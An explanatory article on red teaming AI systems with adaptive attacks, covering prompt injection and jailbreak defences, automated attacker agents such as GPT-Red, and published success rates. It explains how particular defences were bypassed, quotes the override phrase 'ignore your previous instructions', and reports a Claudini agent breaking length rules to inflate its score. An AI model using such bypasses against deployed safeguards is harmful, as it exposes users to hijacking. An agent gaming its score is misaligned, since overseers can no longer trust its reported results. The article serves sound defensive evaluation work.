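# Red teaming AI systems with adaptive attacks, and choosing between internal and external testers

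## What are red teaming and adaptive attacks?

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission or at least in good faith, to find its failures before someone else exploits them. Security specialists have long done this to corporate computer networks. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do it to chatbots and to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as answering email or writing code. They test whether the system will give dangerous instructions, leak private data or, if it is an agent, take actions that nobody asked for.

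CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares red teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. If they get in, the bank learns where its security is weak. If they fail, CSET counts that as evidence that the security works, but the evidence is weak because the hired burglars had a deadline that real ones may not have. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) likewise warns that an AI red team has limited time and resources, so a real attacker may succeed even if all the team's attacks fail.

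A benchmark, by contrast, uses the same questions for every model, which makes their scores comparable. The questions don't change in response to a model's answers, whereas a red teamer routinely rewrites prompts based on how the model answered earlier ones.

An audit is a check against stated requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to verify leading developers' safety and security claims, and to compare their systems and practices with relevant standards, using non-public information. Suppose a developer promises in its policy to filter requests for help with weapons. An auditor would check whether the filter exists, whether it runs on every product the policy covers and who can switch it off. A red teamer would try to get a request past it. The auditor may well use the red team's results as evidence, because an auditor who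 relied only on a checklist could pass a filter that is easy to bypass.

### What the tester is up against

An AI model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the whole product, made up of the model and the software around it. Many companies build only the software and rent the model from another firm. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that a secure, well-tested model does not make the whole system secure, and recommends attacking the system as a whole. In an email assistant, for example, the model only produces text, but the software gives it the company's private files and sends some of its text as messages. A sentence that would only be embarrassing in a chat window can therefore become a data breach.

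A typical chatbot has several defences, also called safeguards. An input filter may reject a message because it contains a forbidden phrase or because a separate model classifies it as dangerous. If the message gets through, the software joins it to a protective prompt, a set of rules that the developer writes and the user normally never sees. The model receives the rules and the message as one stream of text, which causes many problems. The model has also had refusal training, in which its makers taught it to decline certain requests, often by using known attacks as examples. An output filter checks the reply before the user gets it. Finally, account monitoring looks for patterns of abuse over time, and the provider can close the account. Monitoring is probably the only defence with much chance of stopping a user who splits a forbidden job into harmless-looking questions and asks them in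 separate conversations.

Any of these layers can cause a false refusal, in which the defended system wrongly declines a harmless request. False refusals matter when comparing defences, because a filter that blocked every request would stop every attack.

A jailbreak is an input from a user that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an early, harmless case in which developers added the line "browsing: disable" to the prompt and users learned to type "browsing: enable".

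In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone else hides instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. In one common laboratory version, the planted instruction is to print the word HACKED, so a user who asked for a summary gets that word instead. This is harmless, but a model that follows such an instruction might also follow one to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls both kinds of attack prompt injection, "direct" when the attacker types it and "indirect" when the attacker plants it. Nasr and colleagues use separate names for the two, which makes clear whose wishes the attack defeats.

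### What a test has to specify

Before attacking, the team needs a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can do. In CSET's bank example, a team playing cat burglars needs rope and lockpicks, while a team playing con artists needs personnel files and would give itself away by carrying lockpicks. The threat model also defines what counts as harm, which can occur without an attacker. In another CSET example, an ordinary user asks a chatbot for legal advice, acts on a wrong answer and faces sanctions in court. Testers who only plant instructions in emails will miss that failure.

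A tester's knowledge of the system depends on their level of access. With black-box access, the tester sees only inputs and outputs, as a customer does. Some services also return the probabilities behind the model's choice of words, which give an attacker some idea of how close a failed attempt came to working. Grey-box access adds partial knowledge of the design, such as the text of the protective prompt. A tester with white-box access knows the whole system, including the model's weights (the internal numbers set during training), and can calculate how a small change in the input would change the output.

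The attack budget is the number of attempts and the time, computing power and expertise that a test allows. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) object to keeping it artificially low, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise refuse to count a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it in a day. That is the right standard for judging whether a defence works at all, but a company that wants to know what its actual enemies will bother to do must also consider the resources an attack requires. A test result is therefore hard to use unless the testers report the budget.

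Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of target behaviours, on which the attacker succeeds. These two rates can differ widely. If testers try each of 100 forbidden requests ten times and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 5% of attempts, but it is 40% of target behaviours if those successes fall on 40 different requests. The rate also depends on how testers combine results from several attacks. If one attack works on half the targets and another works on the other half, each scores 50%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each target always succeeds. Athalye and colleagues therefore suggest scoring each target by the best attack against it.

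A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore advises testers to set clear criteria for success and use them to decide how many times to repeat each attack.

Each attack needs a grader to judge whether it succeeded. The grader may be a person or a program, and is often another AI model. CSET surveyed 18 tools that could run tests directly and found that more than half used AI graders, with no documentation of how reliable the grades were. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to make sure they had beaten the defence and not just exploited flaws in the scoring.

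An internal red team works for the organisation that builds or deploys the system. A commissioned external tester is an outside firm or individual expert that the organisation hires. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models on behalf of the state. An open competition lets anyone try to attack a system, and the one that Nasr and colleagues ran drew over 500 participants. A bounty scheme pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Outsiders are not necessarily independent, since a commissioned tester may rely on the developer for both its fee and its access. An independent external evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions.

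### Static test sets and adaptive attacks

Suppose a customer-service chatbot has an input filter that rejects any message containing the words "ignore your previous instructions". The developer tests it with a static test set, a list of attack prompts written in advance and run unchanged against every system. If every prompt on the list contains that phrase, the filter blocks them all and the attack success rate is zero.

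Now a tester tries the same chatbot. When her first message is blocked, she writes "set aside what you heard earlier". If the developer bans that too, she can switch to Portuguese or put the words into a picture. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that a picture may get past a filter that only works on text. The earlier result of zero was correct, but it measured only the overlap between two lists of phrases.

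An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence and revised according to how that defence responds. Athalye and colleagues add that it must be made after the defence is complete, using whatever knowledge of the defence the threat model permits. An attack therefore stops being adaptive once the developer repairs the defence, and someone has to study the new version and start again.

Static sets are still useful because they are cheap to run, repeatable, and well suited to regression testing, which means repeating known attacks after a change to check that earlier repairs still hold. But the prompts in these sets are typically there because they once worked against an older model, as Nasr and colleagues observe, and developers have had time to prepare for them. Someone also has to add new attacks, and CSET found that many existing tools built around fixed lists have no active developer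 to do so.

### From ciphers to language models

The assumption that the attacker knows the defence is much older than computers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the system. Only the key, which users can easily change, needs to stay secret. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) draws the general lesson that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a designer should rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace. The phrase filter does badly by this standard because it depends entirely on its list of phrases staying secret, and a tester who guesses the list can get around it.

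Machine-learning researchers had to learn this again with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gets it wrong. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, an attacker with white-box access can find one by repeating a single step:

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{normalize}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

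$L$ measures how wrong the classifier is, and its gradient, $\nabla L$, shows which direction to change each pixel to increase that error. The attacker moves the picture a small distance $\alpha$ in that direction. Proj then trims the change so that the picture stays close to the original. In many tests, no pixel may change by more than about 3% of the brightness range. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 of these steps.

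The attack needs a usable gradient, and many defences worked by spoiling it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand a white-box attacker, and found that seven relied on this effect. The classifiers were still as easy to fool once an attacker got around the spoiled gradient, so the researchers adapted their attack to each defence. Where a defence resized pictures at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a processing step had no gradient, they substituted a smooth approximation when working backwards through the network. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The random-resizing defence had kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its designers tried, but they had dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced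 its accuracy to zero. The other two defences, which both train the classifier on adversarial examples, held up as well as their designers had claimed, though those claims were modest.

Adaptive testing then seemed to become normal practice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that close to none of the new defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences and got past all of them. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out what needed to change, which is effectively a static test. Their own attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools, but they were based on a close reading of each defence and its code. They chose the thirteen to illustrate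 different ideas, and they criticise how the defences were tested without claiming that the techniques are worthless. They also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen.

Following a gradient works much less well on text than on images, because a pixel's colour can change slightly but there is nothing halfway between two words. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG, a well-known gradient attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or about a quarter of a million queries, to tune a string of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Meanwhile, skilled people kept finding jailbreaks by trial and error. Many researchers who proposed defences went back to testing them with fixed lists of old attack prompts, or ran generic attacks on small budgets. Nasr and colleagues judged this testing, as of 2025, to be worse than that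 in image classification a decade before. Their adaptive attacks got past all twelve of the language-model defences they examined, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some of the attackers were people and others were programs, including language models that proposed new prompts in response to scores, but the researchers still chose the attack they thought most likely to break each defence.

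## How is an adaptive attack built?

Most adaptive attacks on language models follow one loop, whether a person or a program runs it. Nasr and colleagues, a team drawn largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, divide it into four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each one came to success, selects the best, and updates the method for producing the next batch. In outline:

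```
inputs:  a defended system, a goal, a scoring rule,
         some starting candidates, a budget of attempts

pool = starting candidates
repeat until the budget runs out:
    PROPOSE  write new candidates, using the pool
    SCORE    send each to the defended system and score the response
             if one achieves the goal, stop and report it
    SELECT   keep the best candidates in the pool
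    UPDATE   adjust the method of writing new ones
report that no attack succeeded within the budget
```

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a small version of this, run on a consumer graphics card and a laptop. The attacker is a language model that receives a description of a harmful behaviour and writes a prompt meant to produce it. The defended model replies, a classifier judges whether the reply is an instance of the behaviour, and the attacker sees both the reply and the judgement before trying again. It gets ten attempts and can see its last six, with each reply cut to 500 characters. The researchers had to add a rule to keep the attacker on target, because without it the attacker would soften a request to argue for a position into a request to argue against it. The defended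 model then complied, and the classifier correctly recorded the attack as a failure.

The scoring rule is probably the hardest part to get right. An attacker who learns only "success" or "failure" can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and Nasr and colleagues point out that the search is then little better than random. They had a separate model grade each attempt from 1 to 10 and also showed the attacker the system's replies.

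It isn't clear how much the target's replies help the attacker. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attack on 100 behaviours with the replies hidden, and on the one model they tested this way, the attack kept most of its advantage over a fixed test set. Much of the benefit came from making repeated attempts. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found feedback more useful in *GPT-Red*, which describes OpenAI's automated red teamer. Given the same number of queries, an attacker that refined its work in sequence succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, especially when the number of queries was large. Both results may be right, since Bayoumi and colleagues used a small attacker model and a stronger one can presumably learn more from a reply.

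A tester who only wants to show that a defence can fail can stop at the first success, but one who wants to find out how many different ways it can fail has to keep going until the budget runs out. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), an automated attacker for prompt injection, allows for both stopping rules.

### Four ways to run the loop

Gradient attacks need white-box access. The aim is usually to make the model produce a chosen sequence of tokens, $t_1, \dots, t_T$. *Claudini* (2026), a study of gradient attacks written by AI agents, gives the quantity to minimise, in slightly different notation, as

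$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid C(x), t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the string the attacker adds, $C(x)$ is the whole input including that string, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each target token. The loss $L$ falls towards zero as the model becomes certain to produce the target. GCG, the best-known method, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for each position in the string, tries them, and keeps the one that lowers the loss most.

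Tokens are discrete, so the gradient is only a rough guide and GCG has to test many candidates at every step. Small changes in wording can also affect a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. A low loss on one request may not carry over to others. In *Claudini*, one existing method reached a loss of 0.02 on the request used for tuning but 0.91 on requests held back for testing. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one of the twelve defences they tested, and they generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

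In a reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker is a language model whose weights change as it learns what works. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker five attempts per session, let it reflect on the response and score after each, and counted the best attempt. They ran 32 sessions on each sample, then trained the attacker to make the approaches from the better sessions more likely. Such an attack can work from replies alone, but their scores mostly relied on the probability the target model assigned to the desired words, so this version also needed token probabilities. Against one detector, the attacker made no progress at first, found a few partial successes by chance midway through training, and then refined them quickly.

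Most of the resources go into training the attacker, before the first real attempt. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training one published attacker of this kind would take at least 78 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor) on their hardware. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so the attacker may learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring. It also encourages the attacker to repeat itself. For example, more than 99% of the published attacker's successful injections included a claim to authority.

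Search attacks use an ordinary language model to rewrite earlier attempts, without changing its weights. They need only black-box access to the target. In the version that Nasr and colleagues built, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight new attempts at a time from a sample of past ones, their scores and the target's replies. The program sorts attempts into a grid by length and by how unusual they are, and keeps only the best in each cell so that one successful style doesn't replace all the others. Each search was limited to 800 queries. The median successful search needed between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

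However, results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers noticed no strategy that was new to the literature or the internet. A search that starts from a good attack also tends to stay close to it. Damianakis and Psounis avoid this by first trying each of 132 catalogued ways of constructing an injection, then refining the failures. With the same 529 attempts per scenario, refining one strong starting attack broke more scenarios than their method did, but their method found working attacks using 31 of 34 broader techniques, compared with 20 for the single starting attack. This variety matters if a developer plans to train the next model on the red team's results, because a model trained on a few techniques may remain weak against the others.

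A program can also learn which known tactics to combine. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that researchers at the bank Capital One started with about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 published jailbreak tactics. Pairing one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possibilities. Their program uses a very small neural network to predict which combinations will work, and updates it after every trial. A single setting controls how much the program favors new combinations over proven ones. A run of 10,000 trials took 70 to 120 GPU-hours. The novelty of the attacks is limited by the list of tactics and the model that turns them into prompts.

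Human testers can work with no more access than an ordinary user has. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, players typed attacks into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and learned whether they had succeeded. There were 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so players who had already succeeded had a reason to look for a shorter attack. People can draw on context and change their whole approach. They are also expensive, differ greatly in skill, and put more effort into some challenges than others. A developer can rerun an attack program to repeat the same test after a repair, but human testers will be influenced by what they learned the first time.

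### Tailoring the attack to the defence

Every defence depends on some assumption about how attacks work. The tester reads the design, and the code if possible, until that assumption is clear, and then builds an attack that violates it.

Designers of protective prompts often assume that attacks succeed by distracting the model from the user's request. Prompt sandwiching, for example, repeats the request after the untrusted text. A tester can check this assumption by presenting the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own. Reminding the model of the user's task then helps little, because the planted instruction appears to be part of it. Nasr and colleagues found that this worked, and saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with and without protective prompts.

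Bayoumi and colleagues point out that the defence also depends on the model following the added instruction while it reads the attacker's text. An attacker can keep revising that text until the model ignores the instruction. They therefore added a second check, in which the same model rereads its reply in a fresh conversation that doesn't contain the attacker's prompt. This check works only if the model can recognise harmful material in whatever form it appears, so a tester should look for forms that it misses. The researchers ran their attack loop against both layers at once. When the second check blocked a reply, the attacker saw only a refusal and had to find a way past both layers.

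Developers who train a model on known attacks assume it will also resist unknown ones. To test this, the tester finds out which attacks were in the training data and tries different ones. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ, a defence that trains a model to keep instructions separate from data, by making its text look like a message from the system itself. A catalogue of techniques like the one Damianakis and Psounis use helps a tester see what the training data left out. With the image classifiers of the last decade, training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed. Training that generated new attacks as it went along did help, but it protected only against the kinds of attack it had generated.

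A filter works only if dangerous text looks different from harmless text. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, so it could search for text that passed the filter and still changed the model's behaviour. Many of the successful injections resembled routine office notes. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block real office notes.

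Testers can also check what happens to the messages that a filter clears. Bayoumi and colleagues first put a classifier at the front of their defence, and only the prompts it flagged as risky received further protection. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests. Those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that design, and the researchers dropped the classifier.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested an output filter that looks for specific strings. The researchers put three secrets in a model's protective prompt, and the filter blocked any reply containing text from that prompt. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose testing tools the paper recommends. The zero-leak result is weaker than it sounds because the scoring program also looked only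 for exact matches. If an attacker had persuaded the model to give a secret in encoded form, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have missed it. An adaptive tester would try this attack and use a grader that can decode the answer.

Other defences rely on keeping something secret from the attacker. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the detector fails to repeat the key. This assumes that any text able to hijack the main model will also disrupt the detector. Nasr and colleagues rewarded their attacker for making the main model do the wrong task while the detector still repeated the key. The attacker learned to redefine the user's task without disrupting the detector's task.

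MELON, another defence of this type, runs the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a dummy request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action must have come from the material. The search attack sometimes got past this defence by luck. When the researchers gave the attack full knowledge of the defence, it soon found instructions that took effect only in the real run. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the test with full knowledge is the more important one, because the dummy request is part of the design and an attacker may find out about it.

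Rewording an attack can't test every defence. Some agents fix their plan of action before they read any untrusted text, so in most tasks that text can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out for that reason. They suggest testing such agents on tasks where the plan depends on what the agent reads, which are also the tasks these designs handle worst.

Running a generic attack program unchanged therefore doesn't count as an adaptive attack. The program may revise its prompts after every failure, which makes it better than a static test set, but nobody has identified what the defence assumes or changed the score, starting points or instructions to match. A success still proves that the defence can fail, but a failure is much harder to interpret because the program may never have tried the right kind of attack. Damianakis and Psounis replayed attacks that had worked on an undefended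 model against three add-on defences, and they describe the results as a lower bound because their program did not adapt to those defences.

### Setting the attacker's knowledge and budget

Before the loop starts, the tester must decide what the attacker can change. OpenAI allows GPT-Red to alter either a single piece of outside material, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instruction files. Programs and language models check each attack and reject any that break the rules. Without these checks, an automated attacker might succeed by editing something that no real attacker could reach.

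Testers next decide what information to give the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis give their attacker the user's current task and the goal of the attack, and after every attempt they show it what the agent did. They do not show it the protective prompt or tell it which defences are in place. They call this setup deliberately permissive, since a real attacker rarely knows what the user is doing and risks discovery with every failure. The setup is sensible for finding remaining weaknesses in a strong model, but reading the result as a forecast would exaggerate the danger. Nasr and colleagues go further and give their reinforcement-learning attacker the methodology section of the paper describing each defence. For a defence that relies on secrecy, it makes sense to test both with and without giving the attacker the secret, and to report both results.

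*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) gives a compact format for recording these choices. The paper covers a different threat, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers, but the format also works well here. It describes an attacker by the number of queries, the number of distinct prompts available, and what the interface reveals. It does not count computation on the attacker's own machines. A provider can reduce the number of queries by limiting how often each account can use the model, and can change what the interface reveals by hiding the model's reasoning.

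Researchers disagree about how to make attack budgets comparable. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks of the same type an equal number of queries, because each query costs money and repeated suspicious ones may attract attention. Damianakis and Psounis equalise computing power instead. One attempt by a rival program used about 24 times as much computing power as one of theirs, so allowing both the same number of attempts would have given the rival a far larger budget. The better measure depends on the threat. Queries are scarce for someone attacking a commercial service that closes suspicious accounts, while computing power matters more to someone who has downloaded a model and can query it without limit.

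The budget should also be larger than early results seem to require. Deep and colleagues first ran 25 rounds of ten attacks against each defence. The five single defences that relied on protective prompts or on screening the user's input leaked a little but weren't broken. Longer runs broke all five, the weakest at round 39 and the strongest at round 277. Scores stayed near zero for many rounds, then jumped in a single round, so a tester who stopped when progress seemed to stall would have declared several of these defences secure. It is safer to fix the budget in advance and report how success changes with the number of attempts.

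### AI agents as attackers

In most of the programs described so far, people wrote the loop and a language model did one or two of the steps. In 2026, several groups gave more of the work to AI agents, which can write code, run it, and decide what to try next.

GPT-Red has a computer terminal and a tool for querying the target. It writes an attack to a file, submits it, and gets back a record of what the target did, often with token probabilities and comments from other models acting as judges. It can then edit the file or write a program to generate variations. In one exercise, it worked out a secret PIN by narrowing down the possibilities over a series of queries.

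OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. In each round, the attacker places text in the defender's task. The attacker earns a reward if the attack is valid and works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. With several, it had to find each one's weaknesses. In an early run against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them. It did this by observing the defenders' behavior, whereas a human tester would usually start by reading the design.

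Training GPT-Red used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models, so few other organisations could repeat it. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks using images, and attacks spread over several messages. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found more working injections than people did in one set of scenarios, but that people may still think of situations or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

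A query limit can be misleading because an attacker who can rehearse elsewhere may need very few attempts on the real system. In one test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then got the real machine to cut a price to 50 cents, among other things. An attack that needs few attempts also leaves account monitoring with little to detect.

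Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AutoRISE*, take a much cheaper approach at Microsoft. A coding agent edits the program that generates the attacks. Each cycle, it reads detailed results from the last run, forms a hypothesis about why some attacks failed, and changes the program. The new version runs for five minutes. If its score goes up, the agent keeps the change, and otherwise it goes back to the previous version. The score is

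$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,(d + n + c + m)$$

where $r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $d$ measures how varied the prompts are, $n$ how new they are compared with recent cycles, $c$ the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and $m$ the share of target models with at least one. The last four terms discourage the agent from repeating a single trick. Producing two sets of 200 attack prompts took about 15 hours and $116, with black-box access only.

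The researchers also restricted the agent to see which freedoms mattered. One version could only adjust numbers, such as how often to use each technique. Another could also add new prompt templates. Both levelled off below the unrestricted version, which merged techniques and chose different ones for different kinds of harm. Although an adaptive process produced the finished prompts, they are a static test set and will become outdated like any other.

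The agents in *Claudini* write new gradient algorithms, so they need white-box access. They started with more than 30 published methods and tried to improve on them within a fixed amount of computation. Most of the gains came from combining old ideas and adjusting settings, and agents that started with GCG alone did much worse. The paper argues that any new defence should at least survive this kind of automated attack. That seems reasonable where testers have the weights, though surviving it would not be enough. In one of the two main experiments, the agents developed their algorithms on three unrelated models before the researchers used them against a defended one. The resulting general attack was very strong, but nobody had designed it around that defence.

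Language models can now automate part of the work of building an adaptive attack, so Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" looks too strong. A language model with knowledge of MELON worked out how to exploit it, and GPT-Red adjusts to targets it has not encountered before. People still set the threat model and the scoring rule, and they have to check how the agent got its score. When one of the *Claudini* agents stopped finding real improvements, it began using longer strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points. Its score improved dramatically, but the gains did not carry over to the targets the researchers had held back.

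## How far do adaptive attacks change test results?

Adaptive attacks usually succeed far more often than the attacks in static test sets. In published comparisons, the increase ranges from about 8 percentage points to more than 90, depending on the defence, the model behind it and how many attempts the attacker gets.

Nasr and colleagues found the largest increases. Designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences in the study, and adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For eight of the twelve, the researchers used AgentDojo, a public test bed from ETH Zurich. In AgentDojo, an AI agent carries out simulated office tasks, and some of the emails, files and messages it reads contain planted instructions. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

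| Defence | How it works | Model behind it | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model to ignore known injections | Llama 3.3 70B, retrained | 2% | 96% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% |
| PIGuard | filters incoming text with a small classifier | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | runs the agent a second time with a dummy request | Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

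MetaSecAlign's designers reported its 2% figure themselves. Nasr and colleagues measured the other fixed-attack figures using one of AgentDojo's standard templates. Jailbreak defences did no better against adaptive attacks. On HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests, these attacks succeeded on 98% of targets against RPO, a protective prompt generated by optimisation, and on every target against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist.

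These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original benchmark, and they chose whichever attack they expected to work best. They also used a different measure for Data Sentinel, recording how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task (over 80%). With the PIGuard filter in place, the agent finished only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. PIGuard's 71% looks better than the rest, but a version that let ordinary work through might stop no more attacks than the other filters.

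The fixed attack was also weak. It never worked against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, even with no defence, while the search attack worked in 75% of scenarios. The fixed attack therefore had a 0% success rate against all seven defences that the researchers put on that model, which doesn't show that the defences helped. Against the same seven, the search attack's success rate ranged from 47% to 81%. Some of the gap between fixed and adaptive results must come from relying on a single old template, and a better set of fixed attacks would have narrowed it.

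The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a fairer comparison in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on agents running an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace. They tested these attacks on tasks they had set aside, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which cover travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

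The attacks did not change during that final test. The increase came from fitting them to the model beforehand, so an attacker can do this work once and reuse the result on many victims. However, the experiment covered only one model, which is now two years old.

Attacks seem to carry over between tasks much better than between models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. Attacks built to work across many tasks also worked on unseen tasks and in unfamiliar settings, but attacks tuned on smaller open models did not work on frontier models such as GPT-5. Bayoumi and colleagues took jailbreaks that had beaten a defended Qwen model and replayed each one once against a Llama model with the same defence, and only 7% succeeded.

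### How much comes from trying again?

An attacker who gets ten tries will usually do better than one who gets a single try, even if she learns nothing between tries. A comparison of static and adaptive results can therefore confuse the quality of the attack with the number of attempts.

Bayoumi and colleagues tried to separate them. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. In the static test, each behaviour had one prewritten prompt, which was given to the model once. In the adaptive test, the attacker had up to ten attempts per behaviour.

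They ran both tests on the undefended models and on the same models with each of three defences. A self-reminder follows the user's message with a note telling the model to decline harmful requests. Spotlighting puts markers around the message and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. The layered defence uses both, then has the model review its own reply in a fresh conversation. The table gives the share of the 300 behaviours on which the attacker succeeded.

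| Defence | Qwen, one fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, one fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

All eight increases are statistically significant. In every case, the adaptive attacker's success rate after one attempt was within 7 points of the rate for the fixed prompts, and the rest of the increase came from later attempts.

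In the test with hidden replies, which covered 100 of the behaviours on Qwen alone, retrying mattered more than reading the replies. Against the undefended model, the fixed prompts succeeded on 33 behaviours, the attacker that could not see replies on 70, and the attacker that could see them on 72. Against the layered defence, the figures were 11, 41 and 48. The difference between the two attackers was not statistically significant in either case, although a sample of 100 could easily miss a real effect of a few points.

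Chance played a large part in individual results. When the researchers reran the attack with a new random seed, the totals were the same, but about a quarter of the behaviours switched between success and failure. They did not run each fixed prompt ten times, so it isn't clear how much of the increase a tester could get just by repeating those prompts.

Other experiments do show that knowledge helps attackers. The search attack's success rate against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when Nasr and colleagues gave it a full description of the defence, and CAISI's red teamers raised their success rate without repeated attempts on each test task.

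The length of an attack also affects the results. In their long runs, Deep and colleagues scored each leak from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each of the three secrets and much less for the bot's name or a fragment of its instructions. With one version of prompt sandwiching, the worst leak scored 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 by round 277.

### Can a static test still pick the better defence?

Even when a static test understates the danger, it sometimes still ranks defences in the right order. In tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, the layered defence had the lowest attack success rate on both models, with fixed prompts and under adaptive attack. Among the four configurations they tested both ways, the undefended model always had the highest rate.

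The ranking of the defences in between was less reliable. On Llama, the self-reminder scored 8.0% against fixed prompts and spotlighting 7.0%, a difference well within chance. Under adaptive attack, spotlighting rose to 31.3%, about twice the self-reminder's 16.3%. A developer who chose between them by their static scores would have picked the weaker defence.

Bayoumi and colleagues plausibly suggest that this difference arises because spotlighting asks the model to read the message in a particular way, which an attacker with several attempts can persuade it to abandon. The self-reminder only restates a safety rule, so they think it gives the attacker less to argue against. But the two defences were indistinguishable on Qwen under both kinds of test, so this explanation can't be complete. A developer who wants to know which is better for a particular model has to attack that model with each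 defence in place.

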